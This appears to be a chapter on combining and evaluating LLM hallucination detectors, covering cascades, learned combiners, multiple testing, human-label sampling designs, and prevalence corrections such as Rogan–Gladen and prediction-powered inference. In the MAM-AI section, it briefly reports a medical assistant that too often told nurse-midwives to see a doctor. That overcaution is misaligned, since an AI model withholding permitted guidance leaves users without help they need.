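Suppose the detector in the worked example sorts the responses like this, and the second stage is an LLM judge with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05:

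| Detector's score | Hallucinated | Sound | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 5 | Flagged |
| Middle | 60 | 195 | The judge flags 54 hallucinated and about 10 sound responses |
| Low | 10 | 700 | Passed |

The cascade flags 84 hallucinated and about 15 sound responses, so its recall is 0.84 and its precision 0.85. Running the judge on every response would find 90 hallucinations but flag 45 sound responses, for a precision of 0.67. Compared with that, the cascade misses six more hallucinations, but it raises about 30 fewer false alarms and calls the judge 255 times instead of 1,000. The gain may be smaller in practice, because responses that confuse the detector are probably harder for the judge too.

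Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, built a cascade of this form for question answering. The first stage samples several answers from the model and uses an NLI classifier to measure how strongly the answers in each pair entail each other. The score is 1 minus the average, so a high score means the answers disagree. If the score falls between the two thresholds, the system puts the same question to another language model and compares the two models' answers. The thresholds control how many questions reach this second stage, and therefore how much computation the system uses.

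Xue and colleagues also tested whether a better formula for scoring one model's repeated answers would make a second model unnecessary. They trained a neural network on the pairwise scores to estimate how well any method could do with that information, and found that the best existing methods were already close to the estimate. Adding the second model's answers raised the estimate, sometimes even when that model was weaker. A simple weighted average of the two disagreement scores came close to this higher estimate. This suggests looking for new information to add to a combined detector before refining how it combines the scores. A code check may help for the same reason, since a registry contains facts that repeated answers don't, but Xue and colleagues didn't test one.

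Some cascades pass only the responses flagged by the first stage to the second. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) used this arrangement to evaluate an app that answers medical questions for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Ren gave the app's language model, Gemma 4 E4B, the right guideline passages for 2,989 questions. Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, then flagged suspicious answers, and GPT-5 sorted the flags by type. Ren counted contradictions and unsupported additions as hallucinations, but not omissions or refusals, since leaving something out doesn't involve inventing anything.

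The sorting changed the conclusion about one design choice. Ren had rewritten the app's instructions because the model too often just told the user to see a doctor. The table gives the flags under the old and new instructions, without a small group that GPT-5 found unclear:

| Type of flag | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 51 | 44 |
| Unsupported addition | 28 | 55 |
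| Omission | 63 | 26 |
| Refusal | 27 | 7 |
| All four types | 169 | 132 |
| Hallucinations only | 79 | 99 |

Under the new instructions, the hallucination rate after sorting rose from 2.6% to 3.3%, even though Lynx's raw count of flagged answers fell. The model refused less often, and some of the advice it gave instead went beyond the guidelines.

Like the second stage of vLLM's system, the sorting can't recover hallucinations that the first stage missed. To estimate how many were missed, Ren had GPT-5 read 50 unflagged answers for each combination of model and instructions. Extrapolating from that sample raises the estimated rate under the old instructions from 2.64% to 19.1%.

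Ren doesn't trust the higher figure, because GPT-5 marked down longer answers for sound details that weren't in the three passages supplied. Qwen3.5-397B, the most verbose model, had the lowest sorted rate in the study (0.97%) and the highest extrapolated one (96.0%) under the same instructions. Ren's objection is fair if the aim is to find wrong medical advice, but Ren's own definition counts unsupported additions, whether or not they are true. The sorted rate is therefore probably too low as a measure of faithfulness. Both stages are learned models, so the study also provides little evidence of how a code check would perform as the first stage.

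### Training a second classifier on all the scores

A second classifier, usually logistic regression or decision trees, learns from labelled examples how to combine the results, whereas in the other designs a person chooses the rule. For example, it can learn to give a missing name more weight when the NLI score is also poor, although plain logistic regression would need an extra feature for that combination.

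In *HALT-RAG*, Goswami and Kurra (2025) combine two existing NLI models with simple measurements computed by code. They split the source and the response into windows of 320 tokens, and both models score pairs of windows. The features are the average and maximum of these scores, the lengths of the two texts, the ratio of those lengths, and two measures of shared words, one of them ROUGE-L. A separate classifier for each task turns the features into a probability. They chose the threshold that gave the best F-score with a precision of at least 0.70.

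The results come from HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated and sound responses:

| Task | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.712 | 0.851 | 0.776 |
| Question answering | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.979 |
| Dialogue | 0.706 | 0.776 | 0.739 |

For summaries, they also removed parts of the system one at a time. The full version had an F-score of 0.768 in this test:

| Version | F-score |
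|---|---|
| Full system | 0.768 |
| Without length and word-overlap features | 0.755 |
| With only one NLI model | 0.750 |
| Without contradiction scores | 0.747 |
| Without entailment scores | 0.723 |

The features computed by code therefore contribute 1.3 points, less than any other part. Goswami and Kurra call every component essential, but they give no margin of error, and a difference this small could partly be chance. The 1.3 points are also a poor estimate of what a code check would add, because length and word overlap describe the form of a response and don't test any particular name or number. Changing 1813 to 1831 would barely affect them. These features may have contributed more to the near-perfect result on question answering, but the test covered only summaries.

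### Whether the scores were tested on fresh data

Goswami and Kurra emphasise that their probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the responses scored 0.7 should be hallucinated. They divide the data into five parts and score each response with a classifier trained on the other four, so that no classifier scores its own training examples.

The later steps don't have the same protection. Goswami and Kurra fit the calibration curve to these scores and report the results on the same scores. They don't name any separate data for choosing the thresholds either. The likely effects differ by measure:

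- The F-scores are probably only slightly too high. The curve mostly preserves the order of the responses, and a single threshold can't fit much noise in a large dataset.
- The calibration errors, between 0.005 and 0.013, are less reliable. For summaries and dialogue, the method chooses a rising curve that matches the observed share of hallucinations as closely as it can, and the calibration error then measures the mismatch with those same observations.
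- The precision for summaries and dialogue is barely above the minimum of 0.70 that determined the threshold. On new responses it could easily fall below that.

Holding out some labelled responses for the final test would resolve this, as would fitting the curve and choosing the threshold within each of the five rounds.

The system can also decline to label the responses it is least sure about. When it left out about 10% of the summaries, precision rose from 0.712 to 0.798. The paper describes the drawback as a minor dip in the F-score, though for summaries the F-score rose slightly. Judging by the published figures, however, recall among the remaining responses fell from 0.85 to about 0.77 for summaries and from 0.78 to about 0.67 for dialogue. Passing the omitted responses to a judge or a person would turn this design into a cascade.

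### Microsoft's combined service

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, describe an early system of this type that Microsoft used in its products. Its models are now old, but few teams have published results from live use. The system combines three signals:

- A trained recogniser finds names, dates and similar entities in the response, and the system looks for any that the source doesn't support.
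- An NLI model scores whether the source supports the text.
- A token classifier marks hallucinated spans.

A set of decision trees turns these signals into one score. The trees are *boosted*, meaning each new tree corrects errors from earlier ones. GPT-4 labelled the roughly 10,000 training examples but was too slow and expensive to check every response. It took 7.9 seconds per call, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 seconds for the NLI model and the token classifier.

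The entity comparison is the closest of the three to a code check, and Wang and colleagues had a good reason not to rely on it alone. They found hallucinations in 34 of 500 sampled outputs, and new entities accounted for only 5% of the errors that could be checked against the source. That percentage is based on very few cases, but it fits the earlier finding that string comparisons miss errors that reuse the source's own words.

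Wang and colleagues then tested each signal on 1,400 summaries with human labels:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity comparison | 0.496 | 0.397 | 0.441 |
| NLI model | 0.539 | 0.591 | 0.564 |
| Token classifier | 0.610 | 0.668 | 0.637 |
| GPT-4 | 0.604 | 0.662 | 0.631 |

Entity comparison found almost 40% of the hallucinated summaries, which is surprising if new entities cause so few errors. The two samples may differ, or the comparison may often have flagged a hallucinated summary because of a harmless entity elsewhere in it. Accidental catches like these also inflated the recall of the type checkers in the section on code.

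Neither the table nor the test on public data includes the combined system, so we can't tell whether the boosted trees did better than the token classifier alone, which already matched GPT-4 on these summaries. The paper lacks the most basic test of a combination, a comparison with its best single signal.

The combined system flagged 25 of 630 bullet points from summaries, and a human reviewer confirmed 15, a precision of 0.60. On live traffic, at least 80% of its flags matched GPT-4's judgments. The two results come from different data, and 25 flags is a small sample, but the gap is what one would expect from a system trained on GPT-4's labels. It may have learned to repeat GPT-4's false alarms, which count as correct when the flags are checked against GPT-4.

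The human labels also contained errors. Wang and colleagues looked at 20 summaries on which GPT-4 and the annotators disagreed, and concluded that the annotators were wrong on 11 and GPT-4 on 9. The annotators' errors were mostly missed hallucinations, while GPT-4's were split almost evenly between misses and false alarms.

### Combining weak signals

A second classifier might also combine individually poor signals into a useful one. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) tested this on model-written review comments, which point out problems in a code change, and commit messages, which describe the change. The 26 signals include the text's overlap with a human-written reference, its similarity to the code, the model's confidence, and how strongly each part of the code influenced the text.

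The best single signal had an AUC of 0.57 for review comments and 0.62 for commit messages. Logistic regression on selected signals raised these to 0.69 and 0.75. Without the signals that need a human-written reference, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.75, so the combination might be usable on new code.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The study describes no separate test data, so the combination's AUC seems to have been measured on the same examples used to choose its signals and set their weights. There were only 440 examples for review comments, and with 26 signals to choose from, some will appear to help by chance.

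The single signals also look worse than they are. For commit messages, overlap with the reference has an AUC of 0.354, because more overlap means a message is less likely to be hallucinated. Reversing this signal gives 0.646, which is better than the 0.62 reported as the best. Logistic regression can reverse a signal by giving it a negative weight, so part of the apparent gain from combining signals comes from this reversal, which would also have improved the single signal.

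The combination's accuracy is less encouraging than its AUC. It labelled 82.7% of the review comments correctly, but about 81% were hallucinated, so always answering "hallucinated" would have been almost as accurate. It labelled 77.8% of the commit messages correctly, while always answering "sound" would have been right for about 76%.

The researchers expected the signals to complement each other because the best ones ranked different examples as most suspicious. This is weak evidence when each signal is only slightly better than guessing, because two random selections, each containing a quarter of the examples, would also share only about a quarter of their members, and combining them would be useless.

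### Controlling false alarms when there are several tests

Under the "either" rule, false alarms accumulate. If four independent detectors each flag 10% of sound responses, 34% of sound responses get at least one flag. If their false alarms never coincide, the figure is 40%. Methods from *multiple testing*, the branch of statistics that deals with this problem, set stricter thresholds when there are more tests.

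Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, apply such a method to four scores that measure disagreement among a model's sampled answers. They first collect a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly. For a new question, they then convert each score into a *p-value*, which is roughly the share of correctly answered questions that look at least as suspicious:

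$$q = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration questions with an equal or higher score}}{1 + \text{size of the calibration set}}$$

If the set has 999 questions and 29 of them score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03. Converting scores to p-values makes them comparable even when their original scales differ.

The method then sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. It flags the question if, for any position $j$ in the sorted list:

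$$q_{(j)} \leq \frac{\alpha}{(1+\epsilon)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}\right)} \cdot \frac{j}{K}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false-positive rate, and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin for the limited size of the calibration set. With four scores, an $\alpha$ of 0.10 and no margin, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. A single p-value of 0.01 is enough for a flag. P-values of 0.030, 0.033 and 0.035 are also enough together, because the third smallest is below 0.036, though none would be enough alone. With a large enough calibration set, the false-positive rate is very likely to stay below $\alpha$, regardless of how the scores depend on each other.

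Li and colleagues didn't combine these scores with a code check, but the method allows it. If a check flags 5 of 999 calibration responses, a response it flags gets a p-value of 0.006, and one it doesn't flag gets a p-value of 1. With only one check and one detector, it is simpler to flag a response when either one does. The combined false-positive rate is then at most the sum of the separate rates, whether or not the errors are independent. Someone who will accept 5% false alarms and has a check that raises 0.5% can therefore set the detector's threshold to allow 4.5%, which gives most of the allowance to the method that needs it.

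The next table compares the four scores with the combination. Each cell gives the lowest and highest recall (%) across four language models, with the threshold set to flag 10% of correctly answered questions. CoQA is a set of conversational questions about passages.

| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral eigenvalue | 61.1–68.1 | 84.8–89.5 |
| Semantic entropy | 50.5–56.7 | 75.9–86.6 |
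| Lexical similarity | 40.0–72.8 | 29.6–57.3 |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 56.3–71.3 | 77.8–90.4 |
| Combination | 57.2–71.0 | 81.7–90.9 |

Lexical similarity, which measures word overlap between the sampled answers, was the best score for two of the models on CoQA and the worst for all four on TriviaQA. The combination avoids such failures, and it had the highest recall in three of the eight settings. But the spectral eigenvalue score, which measures how far the answers spread out in meaning, did nearly as well by itself. Its recall was on average about one point lower on CoQA and less than half a point lower on TriviaQA, and its worst result on each dataset was better than the combination's worst.

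The experiments also don't demonstrate the guarantee. The researchers acknowledge that 1,000 calibration questions are too few for it, and they set the limits by trial to reach the desired false-positive rate instead of using the formula. They counted a question as correctly answered if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers had a ROUGE-L score above 0.3. As explained earlier, that rule rejects many correct answers just because they are long, so the calibration set may contain mostly questions with short answers. A guarantee based on such a set doesn't cover a user whose correct answers are longer.

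Even a valid guarantee limits only the share of sound responses that are flagged. When hallucinations are rare, most flags can still be wrong, as the first section showed.

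## Testing a combined detector against human labels

Few of the teams in the previous section compared their combination with its best component on labels that people had made. A test that makes this comparison has six steps:

1. Fix the criterion, which is either faithfulness or factual correctness.
2. Write the annotation rules, including what to do about refusals, unfinished answers and claims that nobody can verify.
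3. Draw the sample from the models and subjects that the detector will meet in use.
4. Have one person label the whole sample and a second person label part of it. Neither should see the other's labels or the detector's output.
5. Freeze every threshold, prompt, model version and combining rule.
6. Run the check, the detector and the combination on the same responses, and score all three.

The study by Valjakka and colleagues is a good model for the first four steps. Their criterion was factual correctness, and their annotators searched Wikipedia and the web for claims they couldn't settle from the reference answer. The annotators could use an AI tool to help, but couldn't base a label on it alone.

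The fifth step prevents a common overestimate of the detector's agreement with the annotator. Valjakka and colleagues chose a ROUGE-L threshold on two thirds of the answers and applied it to the remaining third. When they instead chose and scored the threshold on the same answers, kappa was 0.01 to 0.05 higher. ROUGE-L has only one number to tune, but a combined detector may have two thresholds, several weights and a choice of combining rules, so it can fit the test labels much more closely.

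### Sampling all four cells

A check and a detector divide the responses into four cells: both flagged the response, only the check did, only the detector did, or neither did. Suppose a team runs both methods on 10,000 responses, with error rates like those in the previous section's worked example, and can afford 500 human labels. It could draw a random sample from each cell:

| Flagged by | Responses | Labelled by people | Hallucinated among those | Estimated hallucinations in the cell |
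|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 280 | 50 | 49 | 274 |
| Check only | 160 | 50 | 37 | 118 |
| Detector only | 1,140 | 100 | 37 | 422 |
| Neither | 8,420 | 300 | 6 | 168 |

The last column is the share of hallucinations among the labelled responses in each cell, multiplied by the size of the cell. These estimates add up to about 980 hallucinations. The "either" rule flags the first three cells, which contain about 815 of them, so its recall is 0.83 and its precision is 815/1,580, or 0.52. By the same estimates, the check alone has a recall of 0.40 and a precision of 0.89, and the detector alone has a recall of 0.71 and a precision of 0.49.

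Weighting by cell size greatly changes the estimated recall. The labelled sample contains 129 hallucinations, and the "either" rule flags 123 of them, which gives an unweighted recall of 0.95. This figure is too high because flagged responses make up a far larger share of the sample than of the full set.

Recall depends on the last cell, which most teams would rather skip because reading 300 responses to find six errors is tedious. If people read only the flagged responses, they learn that about 52% are hallucinated, which is the precision, but not how many of the other 8,420 are. If 1% of those were hallucinated, recall would be 0.91, and if 10% were, it would be 0.49, with the same precision. Microsoft's reviewer read only flagged bullet points, so that review could measure precision but not recall.

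Even with 300 labels in the last cell, the recall estimate is imprecise. Each hallucination found there represents 28 responses, and a 95% confidence interval for 6 in 300 runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 0.69 to 0.91, before allowing for uncertainty in the other cells, so the last cell should get the most labels.

A check that can return "unresolved" needs six cells, because unresolved responses may contain many more hallucinations than passed ones.

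### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement between two labellers can be high by chance. If both flag 10% of responses at random, they agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the two labellers agree, $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $a$ and $b$ are the shares that each labeller flags. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 271 of 300 answers (90.3%), with a kappa of 0.808. Chance agreement must have been about 50%, so the annotators achieved about four fifths of the possible improvement over chance.

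Kappa also depends on how common hallucinations are. A detector with a recall of 0.82 and a false-positive rate of 0.085 has a kappa of about 0.74 against perfect labels if half the responses are hallucinated, but only 0.58 if a tenth are. A kappa from a benchmark with many hallucinations therefore isn't comparable with one from ordinary use, and testers should report recall and the false-positive rate too.

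### How single methods compared with people

Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers and found 401 hallucinations. A second annotator also labelled 300 of the answers, and the two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.808 (95% interval 0.729 to 0.879). Agreement was lowest on TruthfulQA, at 0.690.

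They then compared automatic labellers with the first annotator. The table gives the range of kappa across the three answering models and the total number of errors over all 900 answers. ROUGE-L and BERTScore use cross-validated thresholds, as described above.

| Labeller | Kappa | Sound answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.35–0.47 | 63 | 195 |
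| BERTScore | 0.32–0.49 | 146 | 123 |
| Strict NLI | 0.03–0.05 | 468 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 0.02–0.31 | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, factual-correctness prompt | 0.62–0.78 | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 0.69–0.74 | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual-correctness prompt | 0.71–0.76 | 54 | 58 |

About three quarters of ROUGE-L's errors were missed hallucinations, whereas Janiak and colleagues found that it mostly raised false alarms. The difference comes from the threshold: they used 0.3, but the thresholds that agreed best with the annotator here were 0.03 to 0.07. At 0.07, an answer that contains a one-word reference can be 27 words long and still pass, but a wrong answer can also pass if it shares a word or two with a longer reference. ROUGE-L is not a good labeller at either threshold, and changing the threshold changes the kind of error it makes.

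Strict NLI tests faithfulness, so it flagged any answer that the reference probably didn't entail. Between 98.3% and 99.4% of its errors were false positives, depending on the answering model, and it flagged 94% of all sound answers. Choosing the threshold after seeing the answers raised its kappa only to 0.22–0.40.

GPT-5.4 made the same kind of error when its prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference doesn't support. A prompt with the right criterion removed four fifths of its false alarms but raised the number of missed hallucinations from 4 to 47, which is worthwhile here but may not be for every user. The first prompt told the model not to use outside knowledge, so the low kappa under that prompt isn't really a failure of the model. Claude Opus 4.7 applied the instruction less strictly, so it agreed better with an annotator who was following a different instruction.

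The second prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, so Valjakka and colleagues tested whether the criterion or the format made the difference. They gave GPT-5-mini both criteria in both formats:

| Criterion | Short prompt | Prompt with decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion raised kappa by at least 0.3 in both formats, while adding the decision tree helped slightly at best. Another test removed the extra details from answers that the model had judged for faithfulness, and the model's false-positive rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. This is strong evidence that extra details that were true caused most of the false positives.

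Even with the right prompt, a judge can miss most hallucinations. Llama-3-8B passed a check of six simple cases under the factual-correctness prompt but missed 260 of the 401 real hallucinations.

The study covers only English questions with short reference answers, and the three answering models are small and old. The main results depend on one annotator, and the two annotators never reconciled their 29 disagreements. Valjakka and colleagues also didn't record how often the annotators had to look outside the reference.

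Another limitation is that 258 of the 900 answers, most of them on TruthfulQA, reached a length limit and stopped mid-sentence. For GPT-5.4 with the better prompt, kappa was 0.79 on complete answers and 0.56 on the cut-off ones. Length itself seems to be the main cause of the lower agreement. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A team whose users get long answers should therefore expect worse results than those in the table.

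The study also tests the labellers only separately. Combining ROUGE-L and strict NLI might help because they make opposite errors, but adding NLI under an "either" rule would also add its 468 false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues have published the labelled answers, so other researchers can test combinations on them.

### Testing whether the combination beats one component

Two methods scored on the same responses usually give the same label to most of them. McNemar's test ignores these and uses only the responses on which exactly one method is right:

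$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here $b$ counts the responses that the combination labels correctly and the component doesn't, and $c$ counts the reverse. If neither method is more accurate, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. A test statistic above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. When $b + c$ is small, an exact version of the test treats each of the $b + c$ responses as a fair coin toss.

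In the example with 10,000 responses, the "either" rule and the detector differ only in the "check only" cell. People labelled 50 responses there and found 37 hallucinations and 13 sound responses, so $b$ is 37, $c$ is 13 and $\chi^2$ is 576/50, or 11.5. The p-value is about 0.001, which is good evidence that adding the check improves accuracy. A plain random sample of 500 would have included only about eight responses from this cell, too few to be convincing.

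McNemar's test can also mislead, because it counts a missed hallucination and a false alarm as equally bad, which is rarely what a user wants. "Either" and the check differ only in the "detector only" cell, where people found 37 hallucinations and 63 sound responses. The test statistic is 6.8 in favour of the check alone, although the check misses 60% of hallucinations. It is better to adjust one threshold so that both systems raise the same number of false alarms, and then apply the test to the hallucinations each one catches. The adjustment needs separate labelled responses, or it breaks the rule about freezing thresholds.

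McNemar's test also assumes that the responses are independent, but different models' answers to the same question are not, because a hard question tends to produce several hallucinations. Valjakka and colleagues used a *bootstrap* that allows for this in their pooled comparison of prompts. They drew 300 questions at random with replacement, kept the three answers to each question together, and recalculated the difference in kappa. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval.

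### From the share flagged to the true rate

Many teams want to know how often a model hallucinates, and they report the share of responses that the detector flags. That share is biased because false alarms inflate it and misses reduce it. If $\pi$ is the true rate, $r$ the recall and $s$ the *specificity* (the share of sound responses that pass), the expected share of flagged responses is:

$$f = r\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)$$

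Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{f + s - 1}{r + s - 1}$$

The "either" rule in the previous section's example flags 15.8% of responses, with a recall of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.915. Correcting for its errors gives a rate of 0.073/0.735, or about 9.9%, close to the true 10%. The raw share overstates the true rate by more than half.

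The correction depends on accurate estimates of recall and specificity. If the specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.915, the same 15.8% would imply a true rate of 8.1%, and at 0.93 it would imply 11.7%. The correction's denominator, *Youden's J*, is 0 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. When it is small, minor errors in the estimates produce large errors in the corrected rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how much uncertainty remains. (They treat "correct" as the positive class, so their sensitivity is the specificity used here.) With $n$ automatic labels, $m_s$ human-labelled sound responses and $m_h$ human-labelled hallucinations, the variance is approximately:

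$$\text{Var}(\hat{\pi}) = \frac{1}{(r+s-1)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_s} + \pi^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_h}\right]$$

When hallucinations are rare, the middle term is usually the largest, so labelling more sound responses reduces the uncertainty most. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten responses of each type, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the types.

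They tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the error in the estimated win rates of all six models they studied. But none of the seven judges they examined there was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat an estimate from the same number of human labels alone.

### Prediction-powered inference

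*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, combines a few human labels with many automatic ones without estimating recall or specificity. It starts with the share of responses that the detector flags and subtracts the detector's average error on a human-labelled sample:

$$\hat{\pi} = f_n - (f_m - h_m)$$

Here $f_n$ is the share the detector flagged among the $n$ responses without human labels. For the $m$ responses that people labelled, $f_m$ is the share the detector flagged and $h_m$ is the share people found hallucinated. Suppose the detector flags 15.8% of 10,000 responses. People label another 200 and find 20 hallucinated, but the detector flags 32 of them. The detector overstates the rate by 6 percentage points on this sample, so the estimate is 9.8%.

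*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, $\lambda$, that depends on how informative the automatic labels are:

$$\hat{\pi} = h_m + \lambda\,(f_n - f_m)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the original formula. The best weight in this example is about 0.49. The next table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for each method, calculated from the variance formulas for 200 randomly chosen human labels and 10,000 automatic ones:

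| Method | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.2 |
| With the best weight | ±3.3 |

The automatic labels help only in the weighted version, where they improve precision as much as about 110 extra human labels would. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone, partly because the 200 random responses include only about 20 hallucinations from which to estimate recall.

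These results agree with *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The paper also shows that, for yes-or-no labels, the weighted version is about as precise as an ideal estimator that replaces each automatic label with the share of responses with that label that people judged to be hallucinations. The four-cell design makes the same replacement with four groups instead of two. With 500 labels, it estimates the hallucination rate to within about 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 points for 500 labels chosen completely at random.

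The proofs assume that whether a person labels a response doesn't depend on its automatic label or its true label. Reviewing only flagged responses breaks this assumption. Among flagged responses, $f_m$ is 1 and $h_m$ is the precision, about 0.52, so the original formula would give 0.158 − 0.48, an impossible rate of −32%. The four-cell design avoids this by sampling at random within each cell and weighting the results. Using earlier results to choose which responses to label next requires different methods, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling plan.

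Rogan–Gladen has the advantage that it can still work when the human-labelled set has a different hallucination rate from ordinary use. Suppose the set comes from an older benchmark in which half the responses are hallucinated. If the detector's recall and specificity are the same there as in ordinary use, Rogan–Gladen still gives about 10%, while prediction-powered inference gives about 21% because the detector understates the rate on the benchmark but overstates it in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. A team that can label a random sample of its current responses doesn't have this problem and should probably use the weighted method.

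### Keeping test information out of training

A trained detector can score well in testing for reasons that won't help it in practice. The simplest is that the same question appears in both the training and test data. If the training data contains two models' answers to a hard question and the test data contains a third model's answer, the detector may learn to recognise the question instead of the error. All answers to a question and its rewordings should therefore go into the same split.

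A detector can also raise its score by recognising which dataset an answer came from. In the data from Valjakka and colleagues, 72.3% of the HotpotQA answers were hallucinated, compared with about 30% for the other two datasets. A program that flagged every HotpotQA answer and passed the rest would have an AUC of 0.69 without checking what any answer said. Reporting results separately for each dataset exposes this effect.

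Holding out an answering model tests whether the detector depends on one model's style. The detector is trained on answers from all the other models and scored on answers from the held-out model, as Naser did with citations. A dataset can be held out in the same way. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on two question sets and tested it on a third. Its average AUC was 0.748, compared with 0.793 when training and testing used the same set.

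Their detector reads the intermediate steps of diffusion language models, which write a response by repeatedly filling in masked text instead of adding one word at a time. They also ran a set of audits that would suit most detectors:

| Audit | Result if nothing has leaked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Permute the labels and retrain | AUC near 0.5 | fell to chance |
| Replace the features with random numbers | AUC near 0.5 | within 0.06 of chance |
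| Corrupt the field with the reference answer | features don't change | no change |
| Replace later steps with noise | features from earlier steps don't change | no change at any of 31 points |
| Search for duplicates | none across splits | passed |

Testing a combined detector requires several leakage audits because each one finds only certain leaks. Permuting the labels can reveal that someone chose features or thresholds using the test labels, but not that a feature was computed from the reference answer. After the permutation, that feature no longer predicts the label, so the AUC falls to 0.5, as it would without a leak. Corrupting the reference field finds this leak. Permutation also hides the effect of duplicated questions, which need a separate search.

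A combined detector needs a slightly different version of the reference audit. When someone corrupts the reference answer, the result of a string check that compares the response with that answer should change, but the learned detector's features should stay the same. If the check won't have a reference answer in actual use, the test should use reference answers only to produce the labels.

Labels can pass these audits and still be wrong. Darshan and colleagues labelled a question as hallucinated if none of three sampled answers contained the reference. This kind of string matching often rejects correct answers. They rechecked 1,214 questions on which a model had repeated an answer labelled wrong, and found that only six of the answers were correct. But the recheck used other models instead of people and required a close match in meaning, so it may have missed some correct answers.

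### When to repeat the test

A test result describes one version of the detector, on responses from particular models, with the libraries and databases of that day. Some changes allow a team to reuse its human labels, while others require new ones:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New version of the judge, or new rules for the check | Run it on the stored responses and compare it with the same human labels |
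| New library release, or an update to a registry or database | Review the labels that depend on it, then run the check again |
| New answering model, prompt or subject | Collect new responses and label a sample from every cell |

Human labels can go out of date, just as registry lookups can, so each label should record its date and the versions involved.

Changing the answering model can alter recall even with the same detector. Darshan and colleagues asked each of four models every question three times and separated wrong answers that a model mostly repeated from those that varied. A score based on disagreement between the answers had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.96 for the varied errors but only 0.34 to 0.55 for the repeated ones. Part of that gap is true by definition, since agreement between the answers also defines the two groups, but a smaller gap remained with measures that didn't reuse that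 definition.

Repeated errors made up 16–30% of hallucinations for the diffusion model Dream and 59–77% for the other three models. Dream and LLaDA, another diffusion model, both hallucinated on 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's errors varied, and on 17 the reverse was true. A detector tested on Dream's answers would therefore probably miss many more hallucinations in LLaDA's.

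Reusing a detector's old recall and specificity estimates for a new model can make the better model look worse. Suppose the old model hallucinates 10% of the time and the new one 8%, but the detector's specificity falls from 0.915 to 0.88 on the new model's responses. The detector will flag 17.6% of those responses, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old figures will put the new model's hallucination rate at 12.4%, which is higher than the old model's 10%.

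Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this with real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. With Mistral Large as the judge, Youden's J in mathematics was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's. In biology it was 0.09 for Gemma's and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the judge was little better than guessing on Gemma's answers. The estimates were fairly good in mathematics but much worse in biology, where one comparison with shared correction figures ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each answering model before sharing correction figures between them. If the difference in J is clearly not zero, each model needs its own human labels.

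Between full tests, a team can track the share of responses in each of the four cells without new labels. A sudden change might mean that the answering model has improved, or that a database has stopped responding and the check is flagging everything it can't find. To tell which, people need to read a few responses from the cells that changed.

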